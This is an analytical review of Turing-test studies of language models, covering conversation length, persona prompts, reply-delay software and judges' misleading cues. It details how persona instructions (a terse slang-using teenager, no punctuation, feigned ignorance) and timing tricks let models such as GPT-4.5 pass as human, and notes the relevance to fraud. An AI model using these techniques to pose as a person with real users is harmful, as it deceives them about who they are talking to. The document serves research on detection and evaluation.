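LLaMa gives a fairer comparison because both groups came from Prolific and the model had the same persona prompt. Its win rate fell 9 points, from 64.7% to 55.6%. A two-proportion z-test gives a z of about 1.6, and if length had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 2, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one large enough to push LLaMa well below 50% in a slightly longer game. If its win rate kept falling at the same pace, it would reach 50% after about 21 minutes.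 Two points are too few to support that forecast, but a pass at fifteen minutes doesn't rule it out.

ELIZA's win rate fell too, by 11 points, which is also within the range of chance when taken alone. If the results for LLaMa and ELIZA are combined, z rises to about 2.2, which makes chance a less plausible explanation for both falls. ELIZA's low win rate also makes it unlikely that the longer games simply exhausted the judges.

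It is unclear whether the extra minutes caused the improvement. Each person in the fifteen-minute study judged two games instead of four. If Prolific workers become less accurate as they play more games, halving the number would by itself have raised their average accuracy. The ban on early verdicts may also have made impatient judges reconsider. The study also came later, with different people, who may have known more about chatbots.

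If the extra time was the cause, though, the square-root rule fits ELIZA well. With 22 messages instead of eight, its win rate should have dropped from 27% to 16%, and it dropped to 17%. The rule fails for LLaMa, because more of the same misleading evidence should have raised its win rate from 65% to about 73%, but the rate fell. Unless chance or the changes in procedure explain this, judges must have found something in the later messages that corrected their first impressions, perhaps a contradiction or a repeated phrase.

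In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute study, judges were no more accurate in games with more messages than in games with fewer, either overall or for any one machine (all P > 0.5). But Jones and Bergen did not assign judges to send more or fewer messages. Judges who type quickly may ask worse questions, which could hide a benefit from the additional replies.

### Longer threads for judges who only read

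In the clearest experiment on length, judges read conversations instead of taking part in them. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) collected real Reddit discussions and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write a replacement for every comment. The artificial threads kept the original order of replies and roughly the same number of words. Judges saw a real thread and an artificial one side by side and had to pick the human one. The experimenters controlled how much the judges could read by showing only the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of each thread.

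After attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 judgements remained, and 61% of the judgements were correct. Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that longer threads would be easier to judge, but accuracy showed no significant straight-line increase with length (p = 0.36). They then estimated accuracy separately for each length, and their coefficients give the following accuracies for a typical participant.

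| Comments in the thread | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Accuracy peaked at eight comments, the only length at which it differed significantly from accuracy at one comment (p = 0.002). The two columns follow the same pattern because the statistical model uses the same length effect for both language models, so their agreement is not independent evidence of the peak.

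Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that participants lost focus in the longest threads, or that the longer text had enough natural-looking variety to hide its origin. They had already suspected that some people weren't reading carefully, and asked everyone to add a comment of their own to keep them involved. The loss of accuracy after eight comments is less certain than the improvement before it. The published standard errors give the drop a z of roughly 2, which is weak evidence for a comparison one would pick out only after seeing the peak. Bouleimen and colleagues also describe performance at sixteen comments as close to random, which is fair for Llama 3 at 55% but not for GPT-4o at 66%.

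A longer thread gave these participants more to read, but they couldn't ask questions. The main reason to expect longer interviews to help is that judges can follow up on suspicious answers, so the study is better evidence about attention than about questioning.

Other researchers have sorted finished conversations by length. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness in each pair was human. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 59% to 86% across groups of different length, but did not rise steadily with length. The original human judges were near chance in most groups. Hager and colleagues warn that the longest groups contain few games, and that groups of different length may contain different mixtures of machines. The stopping problem also affects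 these transcripts, since the human judges could end the games early. A study of spoken conversation, *Human or Machine?* (2026), also found no significant trend with length.

### Assigning the length at random

An experiment on conversation length would have to assign time limits to judges at random, with the same model, prompt and pool of participants at every length. The limits should run from a couple of minutes to several hours. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, partly because these would show how well a machine could keep up a long deception outside the laboratory. Judges would need to stay until the end. If they could leave once they felt sure, the experimenters should still compare the groups by the limit they were assigned rather than the time they used.

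To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 65% to 56%, such an experiment would need about 450 games at each length, three times as many as LLaMa played in either Prolific study. Judges could also record provisional verdicts every few minutes, which would show when they change their minds and whether their later verdicts are more accurate. Some judges should give only a final verdict, because committing to an early opinion might change the questions a judge asks next.

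Experimenters should include ELIZA, or another program that is easy to identify as a machine, at every conversation length to check whether judges are still paying attention after an hour. They would also have to report how many people dropped out at each length, because people willing to chat to strangers for two hours may be more patient as judges, or more talkative as witnesses, than most.

Researchers running an untimed test still have to decide how much time to schedule for each session. Temtsin and colleagues suggest about 23 minutes for a game between a machine and a person, which would have been enough for 90% of such games in their study, and at least 44 minutes if the test includes the man-woman game. They intend these figures only for scheduling and advise against using them as time limits for judges.

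## What the machine is told and how its messages are delivered

The machine witness in an imitation test consists of a language model, written instructions, and software that controls when and in what form each reply appears. Experimenters can change any of the three. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, the instructions affected the results at least as much as the choice between the two main models.

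### The same model with and without a persona

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the prompt and 38% without it. Both models did better with the persona in both groups of participants.

| Machine | Undergraduates, with persona | Undergraduates, without | Prolific, with persona | Prolific, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 69% | 28% | 76% | 42% |
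| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 45% | 26% | 65% | 47% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was no more convincing than LLaMa and not significantly more convincing than ELIZA. It was more convincing than LLaMa only when both were given the persona. The persona changed GPT-4.5's d′ by about 1.4 and LLaMa's by about 0.6, a difference that would seldom arise by chance (z is about 2.7, treating the games as independent). The model does matter, then, but perhaps mainly because GPT-4.5 was better at following the same persona instructions.

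Models tested "without persona" still received help. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reproduces both prompts. The plainer one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Both prompts also included the rules of the game, a description of the screen, recent news, a list of popular songs and advice to keep most messages under 30 characters. The software gave the model a common American first name, a city and the current time there. It updated the time before each message, because a model has no clock of its own and a judge could easily catch a witness who didn't know the time of day.

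The persona prompt added the character of a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is introverted and a bit nerdy, and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. It also specified replies of mostly fewer than five words, with no full stops at the end, no apostrophes, occasional slang, some dry humour, and a question back now and then. Jones and Bergen tested these instructions only together, so the punctuation could have affected the result more than the personality did. Brevity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because both prompts included instructions to keep replies short.

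GPT-4.5 won nearly three-quarters of its games as a laconic teenager, whereas a machine that answered just as the human witnesses did would win only half. For these judges, then, there was a better strategy than answering like a typical witness. In a passage included in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, an online philosophy course, Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and doubts that any other strategy would have a great effect.

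### How Jones and Bergen chose the persona

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after a pilot on their public website, turingtest.live, where they tried five prompts and seven models. This persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best and went on to the main studies. New participants judged them there, so lucky results in the pilot can't have inflated the 73%. But that figure is for a combination selected for being convincing, so it is little guide to how an arbitrary prompt would do.

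Jones and Bergen's 2023 test included eight versions of GPT-4 with different prompts and settings. The best version passed in about half its games, but Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, outperformed three of the others. An experimenter who had tried only one of those three might have concluded that GPT-4 was worse than ELIZA.

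### The formal student from Christchurch

Temtsin and colleagues used a very different prompt in their own untimed experiment, where judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in all but one game. They told the model that it was a student at the University of Canterbury with a unisex name, and let it invent the rest of its personality. They instructed it to answer in formal language, use no more than two sentences, and seldom ask a question in return. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors and omit needless punctuation, which seems inconsistent with formal language.

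They also selected their chatbot differently. They asked candidate chatbots, already prompted for the game, whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, then checked them with a ten-exchange conversation. A chatbot failed if it admitted to being a bot or avoided giving a gender. They chose GPT-4-Turbo from the GPT-4 family, which did best, because it cost less than GPT-4. This procedure tests whether a machine can stay in character, whereas Jones and Bergen used their pilot to find the one that fooled the most people.

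To estimate roughly how much of the gap between the two studies the prompt could explain, we can start from GPT-4.5's result with undergraduates and change one thing at a time. The first three rows below are results from Jones and Bergen's games. The fourth is an estimate that uses the square-root rule for a conversation three times as long.

| Machine and conditions | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, up to five minutes | 69% |
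| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona, three times as much conversation (calculated) | 5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with the formal prompt, no time limit | 3% |

When the total gap is measured in d′, removing the persona accounts for a little under half of it, the extra time for about 30%, and the weaker model for about 15%. The last two percentage points are well within the uncertainty of a result based on 37 games. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o could also be due to chance, since it is based on only 119 games.

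These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the extra time were added first, while GPT-4.5 still had its persona, the same rule would raise its win rate to 81%, because judges would see more of the evidence that was misleading them. The calculation also assumes that the formal prompt was about as good as Jones and Bergen's plain one, and only a direct comparison could confirm that.

GPT-4o's results also suggest that the prompt accounted for much of the model's success. With a persona, its two-party pass rate converts to a three-party win rate of about 55%, and without one it won 17%. The difference is roughly 1.5 in d′, about the same as for GPT-4.5 with undergraduates, so a good persona might well have let GPT-4-Turbo pass in a short game.

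### A prompt that the model wrote

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to limit their own influence on the machine's performance. For a three-party test in Finnish, they described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model respond credibly as the imitator. They gave that prompt to ChatGPT 5.2, and judges did no better than chance.

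The model proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. This person writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details, dodges questions and changes their mind a little. In the prompt, the model is told to avoid lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly.

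This resembles Jones and Bergen's teenager, which complicates one of their conclusions. Because models failed without a persona, they inferred that even strong models can't easily work out which behaviour will look human. But ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently describe such behaviour on request. It may be better at this than GPT-4.5 was, or its training data may have included descriptions of the earlier persona. Models may also be able to write a good character but not adopt one when told only to be convincing. Segersven and Henttonen didn't include a condition without the role prompt, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

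Segersven and Henttonen's method makes it easier to compare results across countries and languages, because other researchers can repeat the request without relying on their own feel for local slang. But the same request may produce a different prompt next time, so researchers still have to publish the prompt's wording with the result. Segersven and Henttonen also acknowledge that the method doesn't entirely remove the researcher's influence.

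Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction to the prompt, which was to match the length of the human witness's answer to the same question. Without it, a judge might have identified the machine just because it wrote more. But the instruction also gave the machine information about the human witness that the witness didn't have about the machine. They say this may have helped the imitation, and suggest running the test with and without the instruction.

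### Delays, caps and turns

An instant reply to a difficult question would give most machines away. Turing anticipated this in 1950 by having his imagined witness pause for about 30 seconds before answering a sum. Jones and Bergen's software waited one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply (about 40 words a minute), 0.03 seconds for each character of the previous message, and a random delay to simulate thinking. A 20-character answer to a 50-character question would therefore take 8.5 seconds plus the random delay.

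The delay formula does not include difficulty. A hard sum and a greeting would produce the same average delay if the messages were equally long, but a person would usually need longer for the sum. A judge who timed the answers might be able to use this difference to identify the machine.

Temtsin and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo in its prompt to wait before each answer. A model can't delay a message by writing text, so the software has to hold it back. If their software sent each reply as soon as it was ready, response speed was a cue in their games but not in Jones and Bergen's.

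Other features of the interface hide other differences:

| Feature | Cue it removes or weakens |
|---|---|
| Typing animation that starts after two to five seconds for every witness | When a witness really begins to type |
| Limit on message length | Long, essay-like answers |
| One message per turn | People's habit of sending several short messages in a row |
| Both answers appear together | Differences in response time |
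| Machine's answer matches the human's length | Differences in length |

Jones and Bergen used the first three, and Segersven and Henttonen used the last two. Temtsin and colleagues also enforced turn-taking, which suits chatbots better than people. A chatbot normally answers each message once, but people interrupt, add afterthoughts and sometimes write again when nobody answers.

Jones and Bergen also blocked pasting, which would have made it harder for human witnesses to borrow a chatbot's answers and for judges to paste in a long test passage. A filter stopped abusive messages, which was a sensible protection for participants but also prevented judges from testing whether a witness would insult them back.

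Some of these cues can reasonably be hidden, as Turing hid voices, because speed, like voice, can be irrelevant to what a witness has to say. But each restriction limits the conclusion to conversations that share it. A machine that passes under strict turn-taking might be easy to spot in an ordinary group chat, where people can send three messages before anyone replies.

### Does the machine pass, or the author of its prompt?

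If GPT-4.5 wins only with the right persona, some of the credit seems to belong to the people who created that persona, including Sydney Taylor, whom Jones and Bergen thank for help with the prompt. Segersven and Henttonen argue more generally that when a model needs an elaborate prompt, it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the prompter. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the persona in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study passed by using "social engineering", and compare it with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

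Turing's rules don't obviously forbid this. Proudfoot, who co-wrote that criticism, says in her IEEE Spectrum article that because Turing allowed tricks, a machine could even pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture. But a trick that the rules allow can still make the test easier.

In the preprint, Jones and Bergen called the question of who deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's replies also come from rules that a person wrote, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a language model so that it needed no persona prompt. In the journal version, they kept both arguments and added that a language model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI. They also acknowledged that the failures with the plain prompt matter.

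Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) provide some evidence for the argument about training in *HAL*. They used transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games to find traits that distinguish people from machines. Keeping replies brief and casual without over-explaining had the largest weight. They combined 16 traits into a score and trained several models to prefer dialogues that scored higher. To compare models, they had 69 people play a doctor, chat with two artificial patients side by side, and say which seemed more human. Both patients had the same persona prompt. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, scored 61.8%, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%, with partial credit for ties and hesitant choices.

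Training therefore seems to have helped beyond what the persona prompt did alone, though an eight-point difference on about 200 comparisons per model is not conclusive. The experiment doesn't show that a trained model could pass without a persona, because every model had one and no human witness took part.

Training may also work better for some parts of an imitation than for others. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reviews two attempts to make a model imitate a particular person. In one, training on the person's messages worked better than prompting. In the other, training captured everyday chat style better, but systems that looked up the person's past messages did better on opinions and preferences.

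Even if training succeeded completely, it would still be unclear who deserves the credit, because somebody would have chosen the traits and the examples. Whether the prompt matters depends on the question being asked. For judging the risk of fraud, the relevant figure is the best result that any prompt can produce, since a fraudster can write or copy one. The 36% is more relevant to whether a model can work out for itself how to seem human.

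### Human witnesses without a coach

Jones and Bergen told their human witnesses to convince the judge that they were human, but gave them no character or style to adopt. They suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Earlier organisers gave even less direction. Warwick and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that the hidden humans in the tests at Bletchley Park in 2012 and the Royal Society in 2014 were unpaid and only had to be themselves without revealing who they were.

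GPT-4.5 had to seem human to a particular kind of judge, and it was given a prompt that had already worked on such judges. The people it competed against had no such prompt, though there is a case for not giving them one, since people don't need instructions to be human.

Wellyanto and colleagues put the machine and the human on more equal terms by having both imitate the same specific person. In each of ten rounds, a language model competed against a friend of that person. Judges chose the model in seven rounds, which is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.34).

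A simpler experiment would use two human witnesses, one given Jones and Bergen's persona instructions and one not. The judge would believe that one of them was an AI and have to say which was human. If the coached person was judged human about 73% of the time, the persona alone could explain GPT-4.5's advantage over real people. If coaching made no difference or made people less convincing, the explanation would have to include how the model played the role.

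## What judges expect of humans and of machines

A persona can help a machine only if it suits the judges' idea of a person. Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's mental picture of a human, and how badly it fits the judge's picture of an AI, rather than how humanlike the witness is. Either picture can be wrong. In a game reproduced in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it "had human vibes" while the real person "had human imitation vibes".

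### How judges can do worse than guessing

Suppose human witnesses use slang in 40% of conversations, and a machine with a persona uses it in 90%. A judge who thinks machines write formally, and who relies only on slang, will decide that the witness using it is the human if only one does, and will guess otherwise. The machine is the only one to use slang in 54% of games (0.9 × 0.6). The judge has to guess in another 42%, and the machine wins half of those, so it wins 75% of all games (54% + 21%).

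The conversations are the same in all three cases, but a judge who has learned that this machine overuses slang will apply the opposite rule, and the machine's win rate will fall to 25%. With a judge who ignores slang, the win rate will be 50%.

Judges who do worse than chance must therefore notice a real difference between the witnesses but misjudge which one is human. The confidence ratings in the preprint fit this explanation. More confident judges were more often right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more often wrong against GPT-4.5 with its persona. If the judges had been guessing, their confidence should have had no relation to their accuracy.

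In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) produced the effect deliberately. Participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and holiday-rental sites, and judged which were written by people and which by language models of the time. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time, but they agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken cues.

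| Feature of the text | Readers' tendency to call it AI | Its real association with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely | 23% more likely |
| Repetition | 8% more likely | 47% more likely |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely | 15% less likely |
| Family topics, first-person pronouns | Less likely | No significant association |

Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict these judgements and used it to select the machine-written descriptions that readers were most likely to judge human. New readers judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written. By the earlier conversion, such a machine would win about 60% of three-party games, although the language model itself had not improved. Jones and Bergen used a pilot to select their persona in a similar way.

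### Other reasons to prefer the machine

Judges' expectations of AI also affect their verdicts, as ELIZA's wins show. Some judges found ELIZA too rude for an AI, and one chose it because it was "not helping, which AI doesn't know how to do". These are reasonable beliefs about ChatGPT, but they don't apply to a program from the 1960s. Judges also disagreed about what rudeness meant. One rejected a real person in favour of ELIZA, commenting, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

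Judges may also choose the witness they like better. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises a study in which Porter and Machery had readers rate the qualities of ten poems before saying whether a person or an AI had written each one. The ratings accounted for the readers' tendency to judge the AI's poems human, and Porter and Machery proposed that readers take their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges may have done the same, since one explained a verdict by saying that "the conversation went smoother". But nobody asked the judges how much they liked each witness, and those who chose ELIZA because it was rude presumably didn't choose it because they liked it.

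A win rate above 50% is less paradoxical than it seems, because people also differ in how human they seem. Jones and Bergen point out that if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the games. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% implies that its average impression was more human than about 80% of the impressions that real witnesses made.

Part of GPT-4.5's advantage may have come from seeming less capable. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made human-like mistakes. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, had argued that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because developers build them to be correct while the test rewards ordinary human error. He allowed that further training might change this, but GPT-4.5 needed only a page of instructions to pass.

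### The Finnish test

An outdated belief seems to have caused many of the judges' mistakes in Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish study. They had preregistered the hypothesis that judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance, since models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Finns also use AI a great deal, so they should know its style. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

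In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen recruited participants through a Tampere University database. Of the 66 people who registered, 83% used language models at least monthly. Only 36 of the 66 completed the experiment. Each played two games at once, as the judge in one and the human witness in the other, switching between them on one screen.

In each round, the judge typed one question to both witnesses and saw their answers together. The judge then chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict, and completed about five on average. There was no time limit.

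Segersven and Henttonen counted any verdict with a confidence of 1 as undecided and scored the rest with a measure from sociological research:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 at chance. Adding 1 and halving the result gives an accuracy that counts an undecided verdict as half right.

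| Verdicts | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided | Identification ratio | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, after the whole game | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0.03 | 51% |
| After each question | 66 | 70 | 42 | −0.02 | 49% |

Neither ratio differed significantly from zero, so ChatGPT 5.2 passed by the preregistered criterion. With only 36 games, though, the 95% confidence interval for the final ratio runs from −0.30 to 0.36, equivalent to an accuracy of 35% to 68%. A test of this size would probably fail to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from chance.

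Segersven and Henttonen sorted the reasons judges gave for their 178 question-by-question verdicts into five strategies, according to what the judge had relied on.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic: slang, grammar, typing errors | 58 | −0.35 | 33% |
| Selfhood: memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Technical: known or presumed features of language models | 24 | 0.29 | 65% |
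| Situated: access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Sequential: consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 | 45% |

The 58 linguistic verdicts included about 20 more wrong than right. The other strategies together produced 16 more right verdicts than wrong ones, a ratio of 0.13. The overall result was near zero because the judges' better and worse cues nearly cancelled out, not because the judges had no useful cues.

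Colloquial Finnish was the most misleading cue. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one game, the judge asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. The human recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The machine said not to worry so much about what others think. The judge took the machine for the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

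Segersven and Henttonen had no weak opponent such as ELIZA to show that judges were paying attention, but these verdicts are some evidence that they were. If the judges had been guessing, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about once in 400 samples. Some of the verdicts came from the same people, so the real odds are less extreme, but guessing is still an unlikely explanation.

The judges may have made this mistake because language is a good cue when the imitators are people. In studies of that kind it has consistently been the most accurate cue, because outsiders give themselves away by how they speak. ChatGPT 5.2 didn't have that weakness, and its prompt asked for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. The human witnesses had no such instructions and may have written more carefully because they were taking part in a university study.

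The advantage of the other strategies is less certain. Selfhood verdicts were more accurate than the rest by a barely significant margin (p = 0.043), and the margin for technical verdicts fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). The categories are also rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. Judges who used selfhood cues at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, so they may not have realised that these cues were more reliable than slang.

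### Small talk and strange questions

Jones and Bergen's American judges also paid more attention to manner than to knowledge. GPT-4o classified what the judges did in each five-minute game and could put a game in several categories.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
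| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

Turing's sample questions included a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. Few modern judges ask about arithmetic or chess, perhaps because they assume that a computer would answer correctly. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest for machines to imitate.

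The reasons for the verdicts were similar. Linguistic style was the most common, at 27%, with remarks such as "they had a typo". The flow of the conversation came next, at 23%. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

Judges were most accurate in games where they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models' training data includes a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so these questions may be easy for models to answer.

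Judges were most accurate when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions or whether it lacked knowledge. One judge correctly chose as the human a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". The persona prompt told the models not to claim wide knowledge, but apparently they did not always feign ignorance convincingly.

### Successful strategies may not cause success

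Neither group of researchers assigned strategies to judges, so the results don't establish that judges should type nonsense, though the Finnish results for technical probing seem to support doing so. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that strange messages may have worked because they took the models outside familiar kinds of conversation, or may have come from judges who were skilful anyway.

The choice of strategy may also depend on the opponent. Judges were right in 77% of games against ELIZA and 27% against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Suppose that judges send a strange message in 20% of games against ELIZA, because of its odd replies, but in only 5% of games against GPT-4.5, and that the message has no effect on the verdict. Judges would be right in about 61% of the games with a strange message, compared with 44% of all games against these two machines, so the message would appear to raise accuracy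 by 17 percentage points.

Cause and effect can also be reversed. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who accused a witness of being an AI were often right, but concluded that these judges had probably already detected the AI when they made the accusation. The same problem affects the Finnish categories, which depend on the reasons judges gave after reading the answers. A judge who notices an obvious slip will cite it, which makes that kind of reason look reliable even if looking for slips rarely helps.

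An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning judges to open with nonsense, a personal question or small talk, and giving every group the same mixture of machines. It should compare all the judges in each group, including those who ignore the instruction, because those who follow it may be more diligent.

### How many machines does the judge expect?

Judges also have expectations about how many of their partners will be machines. Researchers have tested the effect of the real proportion more directly with deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, of which either four or 16 were fabricated. Participants didn't know the proportion and received no feedback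 until the end.

Participants who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so they were more inclined to answer "real". Noticing that most of the speeches were fake should have had the opposite effect. Groh and colleagues found no significant effect on overall accuracy. Perhaps participants expected to use both answers fairly often, or compared each speech with the others they had seen. If judges in a two-party Turing test behave the same way, a long series of machines could raise every witness's pass rate.

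Jones and Bergen had the opposite problem in 2023. When few people were online, players of their public game met one machine after another and came to expect that the next player would be a machine too. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the judge had faced an AI in each of the previous three games. Some of the bots were poor, so these players may have noticed that they kept meeting machines, whereas Groh's participants could rely only on their own uncertain verdicts.

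Even after these exclusions, Jones and Bergen reported a general bias towards "AI" verdicts. They suggested that players thought few humans were online, or especially disliked being fooled. However, the pass rates for people and for the best GPT-4 prompt show a slight bias towards "human" (c = −0.20), close to the −0.18 calculated from the pass rates that Jannai and colleagues reported for "Human or Not?". The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on which machines are included. It can also depend on the material. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) leaned towards "human", especially when they judged social media posts.

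Telling people what to expect can also mislead them. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers who believed that every synopsis came from an AI gave all of them lower marks for readability, although people had written half. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was a deepfake, when exactly one was. Of those who picked a single video, 39% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and the rest accused a genuine video. The published percentages imply that about 45% of participants picked more than one.

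General advice to be suspicious has a similar drawback. When participants in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) received tips on tell-tale signs, they labelled more images as fake, which made them more accurate on fakes and less accurate on real faces. Groh and colleagues found that people who first saw an obvious deepfake were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suspect a genuine speech, even though the experiment never mentioned authenticity.

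These participants judged recordings, pictures or short texts, and none could question a witness. The results still suggest that experimenters running two-party tests should tell every judge the true proportion of machines and keep that proportion the same throughout. General suspicion matters much less in a three-party test, but judges can still be wrong about how the machine will behave.

### As the public gets to know AI

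If verdicts depend on what judges expect, a machine's win rate can change even if the machine doesn't. Once enough people learn that chatbots can pose as terse teenagers, Jones and Bergen's persona should become less convincing. Developers can then write a different persona, which may make the cues judges have just learned useless. Kabbach adds that the idea of normal behaviour also changes. People might change how they write to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

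Some evidence already points to a change. In 2023, questions about human experiences were among the most common strategies in correctly judged games, but in the 2026 paper they were among the least effective. Small talk rose from 27% of games to 61%, and questions about knowledge and reasoning fell from 23% to 12%. The models, participants, test format and method of classification also changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the judges.

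The belief that informal language is a sign of a human has lasted longer. In 2023, judges often gave slang and abbreviations as reasons for calling an AI human, but rarely for calling a real person human. Three years later, Finnish judges were making much the same mistake, although most of the registered judges used language models. Regular use may reinforce the belief, because chatbots normally write politely and correctly unless someone asks them to do otherwise.

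Judges don't necessarily learn quickly from feedback, either. Jakesch and colleagues told some participants after each verdict whether they had been right, and paid others for correct answers. Both groups stayed close to chance, at 51% and 52% accuracy. The participants read short texts by early models, so feedback might help more in a conversation.

To measure the drift, researchers would have to repeat a test every year with the same machine, prompt and interface, and with new judges from the same source. They can no longer do this with GPT-4.5, but they could with LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone with enough computing power can run. The fall in its win rate between the two Prolific studies doesn't measure drift, because the games also became longer. Human witnesses may change over the years too, so researchers should also show each new group of judges the same transcripts from 2025, because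 any change in those verdicts would have to come from the judges.

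## Does expertise help?

The judges in most recent imitation tests have been students and online workers, and many relied on cues that misled them. Judges with more expertise might do better, but there are several kinds of expertise, and a judge can have any one without the others. A judge may know how language models work, or may have read a great deal of their output. A judge may also belong to the community that the machine is imitating, as when a rock climber questions a supposed rock climber. Some judges may be good at thinking of questions that people and machines answer differently.

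### Judges who say they know about AI

After the games, Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about how language models work and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy in any of their three studies, nor did age or education. A few other answers predicted accuracy in one group only. For example, students who thought they had judged well tended to be right, but Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how well they had done.

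Jones and Bergen infer that people differ little in their ability to recognise machines. Their data support this only weakly, because each judge gave at most four verdicts in the five-minute studies and two in the fifteen-minute study. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four verdicts right. About eight of the 126 students would therefore have had perfect scores even if all of them had guessed, so a perfect score could not distinguish a real expert from a lucky guesser.

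Luck could also have hidden a fairly strong effect of knowledge. Suppose judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.4 with knowledge of AI. With four verdicts per judge, the observed correlation would be only about 0.15. Each five-minute study would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it, and the fifteen-minute study about a one-in-three chance. There would be about a one-in-five chance that all three missed it, even if every judge rated their own knowledge perfectly.

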